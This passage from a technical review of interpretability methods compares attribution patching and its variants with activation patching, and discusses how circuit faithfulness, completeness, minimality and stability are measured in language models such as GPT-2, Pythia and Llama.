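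Integrated gradients avoids both errors here, but only because a single activation changes along the path. To get the same guarantee for every component, a researcher must follow a separate path for each one, which loses most of the reduction in computation.

### Nanda's first results

Nanda tried the method on GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification sentences like those Li and Janson used. In the first prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the correct next word is "Mary". In the second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the correct next word is "John".

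The estimates were close to the measured effects for the outputs of attention heads, for their queries and keys, which determine where a head reads from, and for their values, which determine what it copies. The estimates were poor for the first MLP layer and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

Much of the error in gradient estimates for the residual stream comes from normalisation, which rescales the residual vector to a fixed length before each layer uses it. Suppose the fixed length is 1 and the patch replaces the vector $(1, 0)$ with $(0, 1)$. A small step along the original vector's direction changes only its length, and rescaling cancels that change, so the derivative in this direction is zero. The gradient estimate therefore includes the increase in the second entry but misses the decrease in the first, and predicts $(1, 1)$. If the output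 is the first entry of the rescaled vector, the true effect is −1 and the estimate is 0.

Nanda expected almost perfect estimates near the end of the network, where little computation remains, but normalisation made them inaccurate there too. Normalisation matters less for a single head's output, which is usually almost at right angles to the rest of the residual vector. Nanda suggests treating the rescaling factor as a constant, which makes the estimate exact in the example because both vectors have the same length.

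Gradient scores fail at the first MLP layer for a different reason. In GPT-2 small, this layer seems to work largely as an extension of the table that gives each token its vector. Tokens are discrete, so a straight line from one token's entry towards another's has no particular meaning.

In one case the error may be useful. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when the heads that normally supply the name stop working. Their compensation can cancel a patch's effect, leaving a measured effect close to zero. The gradient estimate misses this cancellation over the full patch, so it tends to mark such heads as important. Nanda considers this partly an advantage, although it is an error by the standard of activation patching.

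### Two causes of missed components

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared each component's rank in the estimates with its rank in the measured effects, and found two main causes of the false negatives.

Gradient scores can greatly underestimate a patch's effect when attention is saturated. If everything else stays fixed, the attention a head pays to one position is an S-shaped function of a matching score between a query and a key. At a score of 10, the attention weight is 0.99995. Suppose a patch to the key lowers the score to −2, so the weight drops by about 0.88, to 0.12. The slope at 10 is about 0.000045, so the linear estimate of the drop is about 0.0005, more than a thousand times too small.

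The fix is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what happens after them. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes. The same approach works on the toy network, where we would compute $f(0) - f(2) = -1$ directly and multiply it by the gradient of whatever comes after $f$. Kramár and colleagues also score each neuron after its activation function. Intervening there has the same effect as intervening before the activation function, but the rest of the network is closer to linear.

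The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues' fix, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values. When it blocks the later layer, the estimate is 1.00, so cancellation can no longer reduce the neuron's average to zero.

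GradDrop recovered three neurons that the gradient scores had badly missed on one prompt pair in the largest model. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel, but the third had no direct effect. GradDrop takes an extra backward pass for every layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

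Attribution patching with both repairs is called AtP\*, and Kramár and colleagues use it as a filter. They rank all components by estimated effect, run activation patching on them starting with the highest-ranked, and discard the false alarms. To compare methods, they counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching did better than every alternative they tried, such as patching components in blocks and then splitting up the blocks with large effects, and AtP\* did better still. Both methods were only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text than on carefully matched prompts.

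The filter may have missed components with large effects, so they also patched random subsets of the components outside the top of the ranking. For each component, they compared the average effect of the subsets that included it with the average effect of those that did not. A component with a large effect would make these averages differ, so a statistical test can put an upper limit on the effect of any missed component. The limit depends on the effects of components roughly adding up when they are patched together.

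These experiments concern how components rank by effect size. Kramár and colleagues say they present no evidence on how close the estimated effect sizes are to the measured ones, because anyone who needs an effect size can measure it by patching the component.

### How far off the sizes are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, do measure the sizes. They take the Taylor expansion one step further. With $\delta = a' - a$, the error of the estimate is

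$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the output curves as the activation changes. An extra backward pass gives the first term without computing the whole matrix. Adding it to the estimate is the one-step correction, and a multi-step version divides the patch into shorter moves and corrects each of them.

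They tested models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, they report the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. Attribution patching's error ran from 7% to 69% over fourteen combinations of model and task. The table shows five of them, where "names" is the task with John and Mary and "facts" is factual recall:

| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
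|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On Pythia-410M, the patch is so large that a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. On factual recall, no correction helps much. Integrated gradients with ten steps also helped little, reducing the error for facts in Pythia-410M from 69% with the plain estimate to 64%. This is odd because integrated gradients along the path of a single patch must converge to the true effect as the number of steps grows. Either the output curves too sharply for ten steps to approximate well, or the estimated and measured patches differ in some other way.

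These errors can change which components a researcher thinks matter. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated words has the seventh-largest true effect on the task with names. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also flag a component for more careful treatment when the correction is large compared with the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, their recommended threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and about two thirds of the flags were false alarms.

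Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, so local repairs such as those in AtP\* are incomplete. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Kramár and colleagues had found that their local repair removed most of the false negatives among attention components. Both can be right because the worst misses in the earlier work were queries and keys, which feed directly into the saturated function, while Zhang and Wang scored heads and neurons. A second-order correction can also fail under saturation. In the toy network at $a = 2$, the slope and curvature are both zero, so the one-step correction also predicts no effect.

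In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch some neurons and use the results to correct the gradient estimates for the rest. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. They therefore patch a small representative sample of a layer's neurons, take the median error, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. They use the remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 real patches per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because a shift based on the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

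Averaging over many prompts does not remove these errors, because a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. For the same reason, a correction can be learned from earlier prompts. On factual completion, this correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79%. On the task with names in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because it was learned from prompts on which the corrected components had unusually large estimates.

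### LRP coefficients in place of gradients

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP's backward rules. The method, relevance patching (RelP), still needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

In a network of piecewise-linear units, LRP's basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, so the substitution would change little. Transformers also contain normalisation and smooth activation functions, and RelP and the gradient handle these differently. RelP's rule for normalisation holds the rescaling factor constant, which is the fix Nanda suggested and which attribution graphs also use.

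The LRP rule for activation functions works similarly. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. GELU reaches its minimum, about −0.17, at $x = -0.75$. The slope there is zero, so the gradient predicts no change if a patch moves $x$ to 0, but the true change is 0.17. The LRP rule holds the factor at its current value of 0.23 and predicts $0.75 \times 0.23 = 0.17$. This rule is exact only for patches to zero. For a patch to $x = 2$, it predicts a change of 0.62, but the true change is 2.12.

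Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs for the task with names, in eight models. The table gives the Pearson correlation with the measured effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP:

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
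| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

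For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956. The gradient was already accurate for attention outputs in most models, so gains there were small, and GPT-2 Small got slightly worse. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use a special rule for attention, which may have limited the gains. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP was better than the gradient everywhere, but its correlation never exceeded 0.622.

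Even the highest correlations don't show that the scores are the right size, since a Pearson correlation ignores their overall scale. A few components with very large effects can also dominate the correlation. Part of the very large gain in the GPT-2 models may come from the first MLP layer, which has a large effect that gradients estimate badly. All the correlations are for one task with a fixed sentence pattern, although RelP also selected whole circuits for another task about as well as integrated gradients did.

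Close agreement between attribution patching and activation patching in one model is a poor guide to whether they will agree in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the methods in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in $\pi_{0.5}$. For changes to a direction in the instruction, attribution patching predicted a positive effect in $\pi_{0.5}$, the largest for any type of change, but the measured effect was negative.

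### Scores built for a different replacement

A gradient score can also fail because it predicts the effect of a different intervention from the one researchers carry out. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested this in a network small enough to check completely. The network, flyvis, models the visual system of a fruit fly, and its wiring follows an anatomical map of the fly's brain. It has 604 classes of connection, each joining one type of cell to another. Dhawan intervened on all 604 in ten trained versions of the model and measured both the motion the model computes for a drifting striped pattern and the reversed motion it computes when the pattern's light and dark stripes swap as it moves.

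Dhawan replaced a connection's current with zero, with its average over films of motion in other directions, or with its value during the other stimulus. Dhawan used other films for the average because averaging over the same film would put some information about that film back into the network.

To estimate the effect of removing a connection, one multiplies its strength $w_j$ by the gradient of the output $M$ with respect to that strength. If a current $r_j$ takes its place, the estimate needs a second term:

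$$w_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_j} \;-\; \langle \nabla_x M,\; r_j\rangle$$

where $x$ is the input that the cells receive. The first term estimates the contribution that the network loses and the second estimates how much the replacement restores. Suppose a connection always supplies a current of 5, whatever is on the screen. Removing it may change the output a great deal, but replacing it with its average, which is also 5, changes nothing. The first term is large in both cases, and only the full formula gives zero for the second.

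The next table shows how well each score agreed with the measured effects. The rank correlations are averages over the ten models and two outputs. The last column gives the probability that the gradient score ranks a connection from the true top 20 above one from outside it:

| Score built for | Measured intervention | Gradient: rank correlation | Integrated gradients: rank correlation | Gradient: finding the top 20 |
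|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Removal | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.927 |
| Removal | Average | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.933 |
| Average | Average | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.970 |
| Removal | Other stimulus | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.943 |
| Other stimulus | Other stimulus | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.961 |

For replacement by an average, the gradient's rank correlation was 0.872 when the score matched the intervention and 0.126 when it did not. Noise among unimportant connections does not explain this gap, because the gap was nearly as wide when Dhawan compared only the connections with large effects. The mismatched score was still a usable filter, since its top 20 contained about 10 of the true top 20, compared with about 13 for the matched score. Someone who checked only whether a method finds the important connections would therefore have mostly missed the problem.

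Integrated gradients did worse than the single gradient in every pairing. Its path changed all 604 connections together, while each measurement changed only one, so it averaged slopes from network states that no single intervention produces. The method gave an exact answer for the toy network, but that exactness does not carry over to a path that changes all the connections at once.

### Methods that agree with one another

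Without measured effects, researchers may take agreement among attribution methods as a sign that the scores are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tests this idea on latents from a sparse autoencoder in the eighth layer of GPT-2 small. The researchers trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict from 116 latents whether a film review was positive. They scored each latent's contribution to the probe's answer with SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input. They then raised each latent inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

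The rank correlations between the three methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. The three methods explain the same probe with similar baselines, so they could agree with one another regardless of how GPT-2 uses the latents.

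The scores explain the probe, but the interventions measure GPT-2's own output. This mismatch, rather than a flaw in the attribution methods, may explain the low correlations with measured effects. If the probe relies on a latent that GPT-2's later layers don't use, a perfect explanation of the probe would fail this test. The researchers chose this comparison because people use such scores to learn about the language model. Changing the latents and measuring the probe's output as well would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

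Some of the apparent successes also had to be checked on active latents alone. Ablating a latent that is already inactive in a sentence does nothing, so a score can do well just by separating active latents from inactive ones. With inactive latents included, SHAP scores for an individual sentence predicted the size of ablation effects much better than SHAP scores averaged over many sentences, with correlations of 0.345 and −0.223. Among active latents only, the averaged scores did better, with a correlation of 0.371 compared with 0.077 for the individual scores.

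In a final test, the researchers edited sentences to change their sentiment in a known place, then checked whether the scores picked out the latents whose activation had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP ranked a changed latent above an unchanged one 79.2% of the time. When they deleted a sentiment word, it did so only 52.0% of the time, close to chance, although GPT-2's output had moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions. The researchers suspect that a deletion changes many latents slightly, each by too little to detect.

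### What a patch can certify

In most of this work, researchers compare gradient scores with activation patching results, so even a perfect match can establish no more than patching itself does. A patch shows only how one output measure changes when one component's value is replaced with one other value, on the prompts tested.

The restriction to one component matters when components depend on each other. Nanda contrasts an output that needs both of two components with an output that needs either of them:

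| The right answer needs | Copy one activation from the run with the right answer into the other run | Copy one activation in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | No effect | Destroys the right answer |
| A or B | Restores the right answer | No effect |

Patching in both directions distinguishes these simple cases, but in general researchers have to patch several components together. The 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL form 719,400 pairs, not counting positions or larger groups. Attribution patching doesn't help here, because its linear estimate for a group is just the sum of the estimates for its members.

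Later layers can also compensate for a patch, as the backup heads do. Kramár and colleagues point out that the effect measured by activation patching is then smaller than the component's direct contribution to the output would suggest. Averaging over prompts can also hide effects. Kramár and colleagues found components that matter on a single prompt, such as those that respond to one particular name, but whose effects would average out over a large set of prompts.

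The choice of prompts limits what a researcher can conclude about a component's function. Nanda describes a head in a small model that completes descriptions of computer code. In one part of the circuit, the head continues repeated text, and in another it attends to the previous token. A researcher who patched the head only in the first setting could have concluded that it generally continues repeated text. However, the head did badly on a separate test with repeated random tokens.

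Even exact measurements of every component's individual effect do not identify a set of components that can produce the behaviour together. Dhawan ranked the fly model's connections by their measured effects, kept the highest-ranked ones and removed the rest. The model needed a median of 320 of its 604 connections to compute roughly the right motion in at least six of eight test films.

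## Keeping only the circuit and removing the rest

Dhawan's last experiment on the fly model tested many connections as a group, which single patches cannot do. Researchers test circuits in language models in much the same way. They rank the connections by attribution score, keep the highest-ranked ones, ablate all the others, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

### Running a circuit on its own

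In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge joins each node to every later node that receives its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. To test a circuit on "The keys on the cabinet", they run the model on a corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", and save the activations. They then run it on the original prompt, but give every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted run. If the circuit contains what the model needs to make the verb agree, the output should still favour "are" over "is".

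The behaviour has a different scale in each task, so they normalise it:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Here $m$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ is the whole model's performance on the original prompts, and $b'$ is its performance on the corrupted ones. On the task with names, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.80 on the original prompts and 0.03 on the corrupted ones. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.0 has a faithfulness of (3.0 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03) = 0.79.

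The faithfulness score is easy to misread when the corrupted prompt has its own right answer. In a task where the model names the country of a capital city, the corrupted prompt contains another capital, and the logit difference between the two countries goes from 6.12 on the original prompt to −6.72 on the corrupted one. A circuit with no preference between the countries would have a logit difference of 0 but a faithfulness of 6.72 / 12.84 = 0.52.

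"Faithfulness" here has a narrower meaning than Jacovi and Goldberg's, because the test compares the outputs of the circuit and the model without checking how the circuit produces them. Like pixel deletion, the test may also put the network in a state that never occurred in training, in this case a mixture of two prompts.

### Completeness and minimality

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand which attention heads in GPT-2 small carry out the task with names. Some, the name movers, copy a name to the output, while others steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When the researchers replaced all the other heads' outputs with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

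They also found that knocking out all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A circuit could therefore reproduce the model's output without containing everything the model can use. To detect this, they added a criterion called completeness. If one removes the same set of components $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, the two should still perform alike:

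$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big| \ \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference. Suppose a model has two identical pathways, and either is enough to produce a logit difference of 4. A circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful. Removing that pathway leaves the circuit with a difference of 0 and the model with 4, which exposes the omission.

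Minimality requires that, for each component of a circuit, there is some set $K$ of other components such that removing the component after removing $K$ substantially changes the circuit's performance. A circuit with both pathways passes, because each pathway becomes essential once the other is removed.

The number of possible sets doubles with each added component, so nobody can check them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. But when they built a set one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. Their evidence for minimality met a low bar, since it showed only that each head could change the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

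"Interpretability in the Wild" compared its circuit with a smaller one that left out the backup heads and the "negative" name movers, which push against the right name. The smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. Faithfulness alone would therefore favour the circuit with known omissions. Removing random sets of heads from both circuit and model showed that the smaller circuit was less complete, but a search for the sets that produced the largest gaps found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

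### Choosing edges with gradients

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used attribution patching to choose a circuit's edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of patching each edge, ranks the edges by the size of that estimate, and keeps the top $k$. They compared it with ACDC, a slower search that patches edges one at a time and discards those with little effect.

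They judged EAP and ACDC by how well each recovered circuits that researchers had already found for three tasks: the task with names, completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, and filling in a variable name in the documentation of a Python function. EAP did best on two of the tasks, and ACDC did best on the third with one of its two output measures.

EAP came out ahead even though its estimates of effects were inaccurate. On the Python task, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Running ACDC on only the edges EAP kept worked better than EAP alone, which fits Nanda's view of attribution patching as a filter. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the reference circuits are imperfect, so a method could score lower for finding something the original researchers missed.

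### High overlap without faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues argued that researchers should measure faithfulness instead of overlap with a reference circuit, because faithfulness justifies studying a circuit in place of the whole model. A circuit can contain most of the reference circuit's nodes and still have low faithfulness. For the task with names, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of those nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for the task with years had 51%.

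Leaving out a single edge can eliminate a circuit's faithfulness. On the verb agreement task, EAP scored the edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, and its circuits had no faithfulness until they contained about 1,000 edges.

To improve the scores, Hanna and colleagues combined EAP with integrated gradients. EAP-IG blends the word embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ steps and averages the gradient over the blends. The score of the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ is

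$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and corrupted prompts, $z$ and $z'$ are the prompts' embeddings, $L$ is the loss, and the derivative is with respect to the input of $v$. A flat slope at the original prompt no longer forces the score to zero. They used five steps and found that three would probably have been enough.

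Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, circuits found by EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those found by EAP. Their faithfulness was higher by at least 0.2 at every circuit size on the country-naming task, and by about 0.1 for small circuits on the task with years. On the task with names, both methods levelled off near 0.6, while circuits chosen by actual activation patching soon passed 0.8.

EAP-IG succeeded because it ranked the few dozen most important edges better than EAP did, and a small circuit depends on those edges. Overall, its errors were about as large as EAP's, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with the measured effects. These results are compatible with Dhawan's finding that integrated gradients predicted single interventions poorly when its path changed everything at once.

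Overlap also misleads when researchers ask whether a model solves two tasks in the same way. One of the six tasks was to name a category, such as gems for diamonds. The circuits for the category and country tasks had a node overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical. The much larger category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

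### A common benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods under the same conditions. Its circuit tasks are indirect object identification (completing a sentence with the right name), two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts, and the benchmark includes a private test set for ranking new methods.

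The benchmark measures faithfulness $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The area under the curve rewards methods for finding components that help performance. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises circuits that do better than the model as well as those that do worse:

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

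where $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges. The table gives this distance for some of the methods (lower is better). The last column is for a small model with a known circuit and shows how well each method separated its edges from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Harder ARC questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit |
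|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Activation patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs does best on average by both measures. But its lead over plain EAP is small. Across the eleven combinations of task and model, its average distance is about 0.07, compared with 0.08 for EAP and 0.09 for EAP-IG with blended activations.

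Real activation patching did much worse than its gradient approximations on Qwen-2.5. It was so slow that the researchers used fewer examples, which may partly explain the result. They also point out that measuring edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed together.

Circuits small enough for a person to study have little effect on the distance, because it weights each range of sizes by its width. Half the weight goes to circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness up to 2% of the edges and perfect faithfulness from 5% upwards would still have a distance of about 0.03, about the same as the best methods in the table. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges.

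MIB later became the basis of a shared task, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), explored combining several circuit-finding methods into ensembles. In a separate track on locating particular concepts inside a model, nonlinear methods substantially improved results.

### How the ablation changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders list six choices that researchers make when they ablate everything outside the circuit. These include whether to replace nodes or edges, what value to insert, and whether to treat each position in the prompt separately. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

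Miller and colleagues then retested the circuit for the task with names. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which leaves in place many edges that the description excludes. When Miller and colleagues ablated the excluded edges instead, at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. The isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did, so it matched the model less closely than the reported score of 87% indicated. Inserting values from single prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating at every position.

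The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the average difference. But it recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, which average to 137.5%. Averaging the percentages also gave a substantially higher score for the real circuit. Its percentages varied widely across prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

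The circuit for the Python task had similar problems. Its score fell when Miller and colleagues ablated everything outside the positions its discoverers specified, which suggests that important computation happens at other positions. Replacing edge values with those from a single prompt also gave much lower scores than replacing them with averages.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task, not that the scores are meaningless. If the removed parts are set to zero, a circuit for the task with names must include whatever makes the model output a name at all, but if they are set to their averages over similar sentences, the circuit only has to choose the right name.

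They support this argument with a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program for computing the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One edge carries only each letter's position, which is the same in every prompt. Setting the edge to zero breaks the program, but replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the edge belongs to the correct circuit only under zero ablation. An earlier comparison of three search methods used replacements from other prompts but graded the results against the circuit for zero ablation, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Once the ablations matched and all the methods scored edges instead of nodes, all three recovered the circuit perfectly, including one that uses a gradient approximation.

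A good reply to the charge that faithfulness scores are arbitrary is that a score has a definite value, which others can check, once researchers fix the task, the ablation, the output measure and the prompts. Fixing these also narrows the claim, especially fixing the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested EAP circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's edges on variants of the task with names. Four circuits, each found on a different variant, scored between −0.47 and −0.12 on sentences that mention the two names in one order, and between −0.02 and 0.20 on sentences with the other order. The order of the names in the test sentences affected the scores more than which variant the circuit was found on.

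### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

A high score still needs a standard of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the informal criteria into three strict tests:

- For equivalence, the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts, with a tolerance of ten percentage points.
- For independence, once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network should be unrelated to the full model's performance on the same prompts.
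- For minimality, removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

Two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, the one for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, the one for the Python task passed only minimality, and the ones for names and years in GPT-2 small passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the names circuit and about 50% from the years circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

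These two circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A circuit can therefore account for much of a behaviour without being the exact, self-contained mechanism that the strict tests require.

Some of the passes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the equivalence and independence tests assume that the circuit is ideal and it passes unless the data show otherwise. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. They also found that when they knocked out parts of the model by inserting values from a similar prompt, knocking out the circuit for names or years did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This did not happen when they inserted zeros instead, and they conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

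### Stability and specificity

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, asked whether the same procedure finds the same circuit twice. They ran EAP and its variants on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared edges by the number of edges in either circuit. They changed the prompts by drawing at random from the original set with repeats, by generating new sets, or by rephrasing. The table averages the results over models and tasks, and the error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model gave different answers:

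| Change to the prompts | Overlap between circuits | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Rephrasing | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of 100 edges each with a Jaccard overlap of 0.56 share about 72 edges. Rephrasing the prompts seems the least harmful change, but Méloux and colleagues did not rephrase the verb-agreement prompts, so the averages for rephrasing cover fewer tasks.

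Part of the instability comes from the model. On the task with names in GPT-2 small, the measured effect of patching an edge varied across prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean, so the approximation added more noise.

Changing the method's settings could have an even larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the years task, with only three edges in common (an overlap of 0.086). Both circuits disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the prompts, so different circuits did equally well. The circuits compared on the task with names had 12 edges or fewer and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of the prompts. They failed the faithfulness test, so the differences between them do not show that successful circuits are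 unstable.

Méloux and colleagues also count every edge equally and acknowledge that a stable core could exist among the strongest edges. They recommend that researchers resample their prompts and report how much the circuit changes.

A circuit could be stable and still reveal little about the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models. They defined each prompt's circuit as the top 10% of components by attribution score, and the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. When the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit under EAP-IG.

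They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, compared with 5.4 points under RelP. By contrast, removing circuits of single neurons lowered accuracy on their own task far more than on other tasks, but the task circuit covered a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit.

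The circuits also differed more between attribution methods than between tasks. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP layers, which made up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma-2 models.

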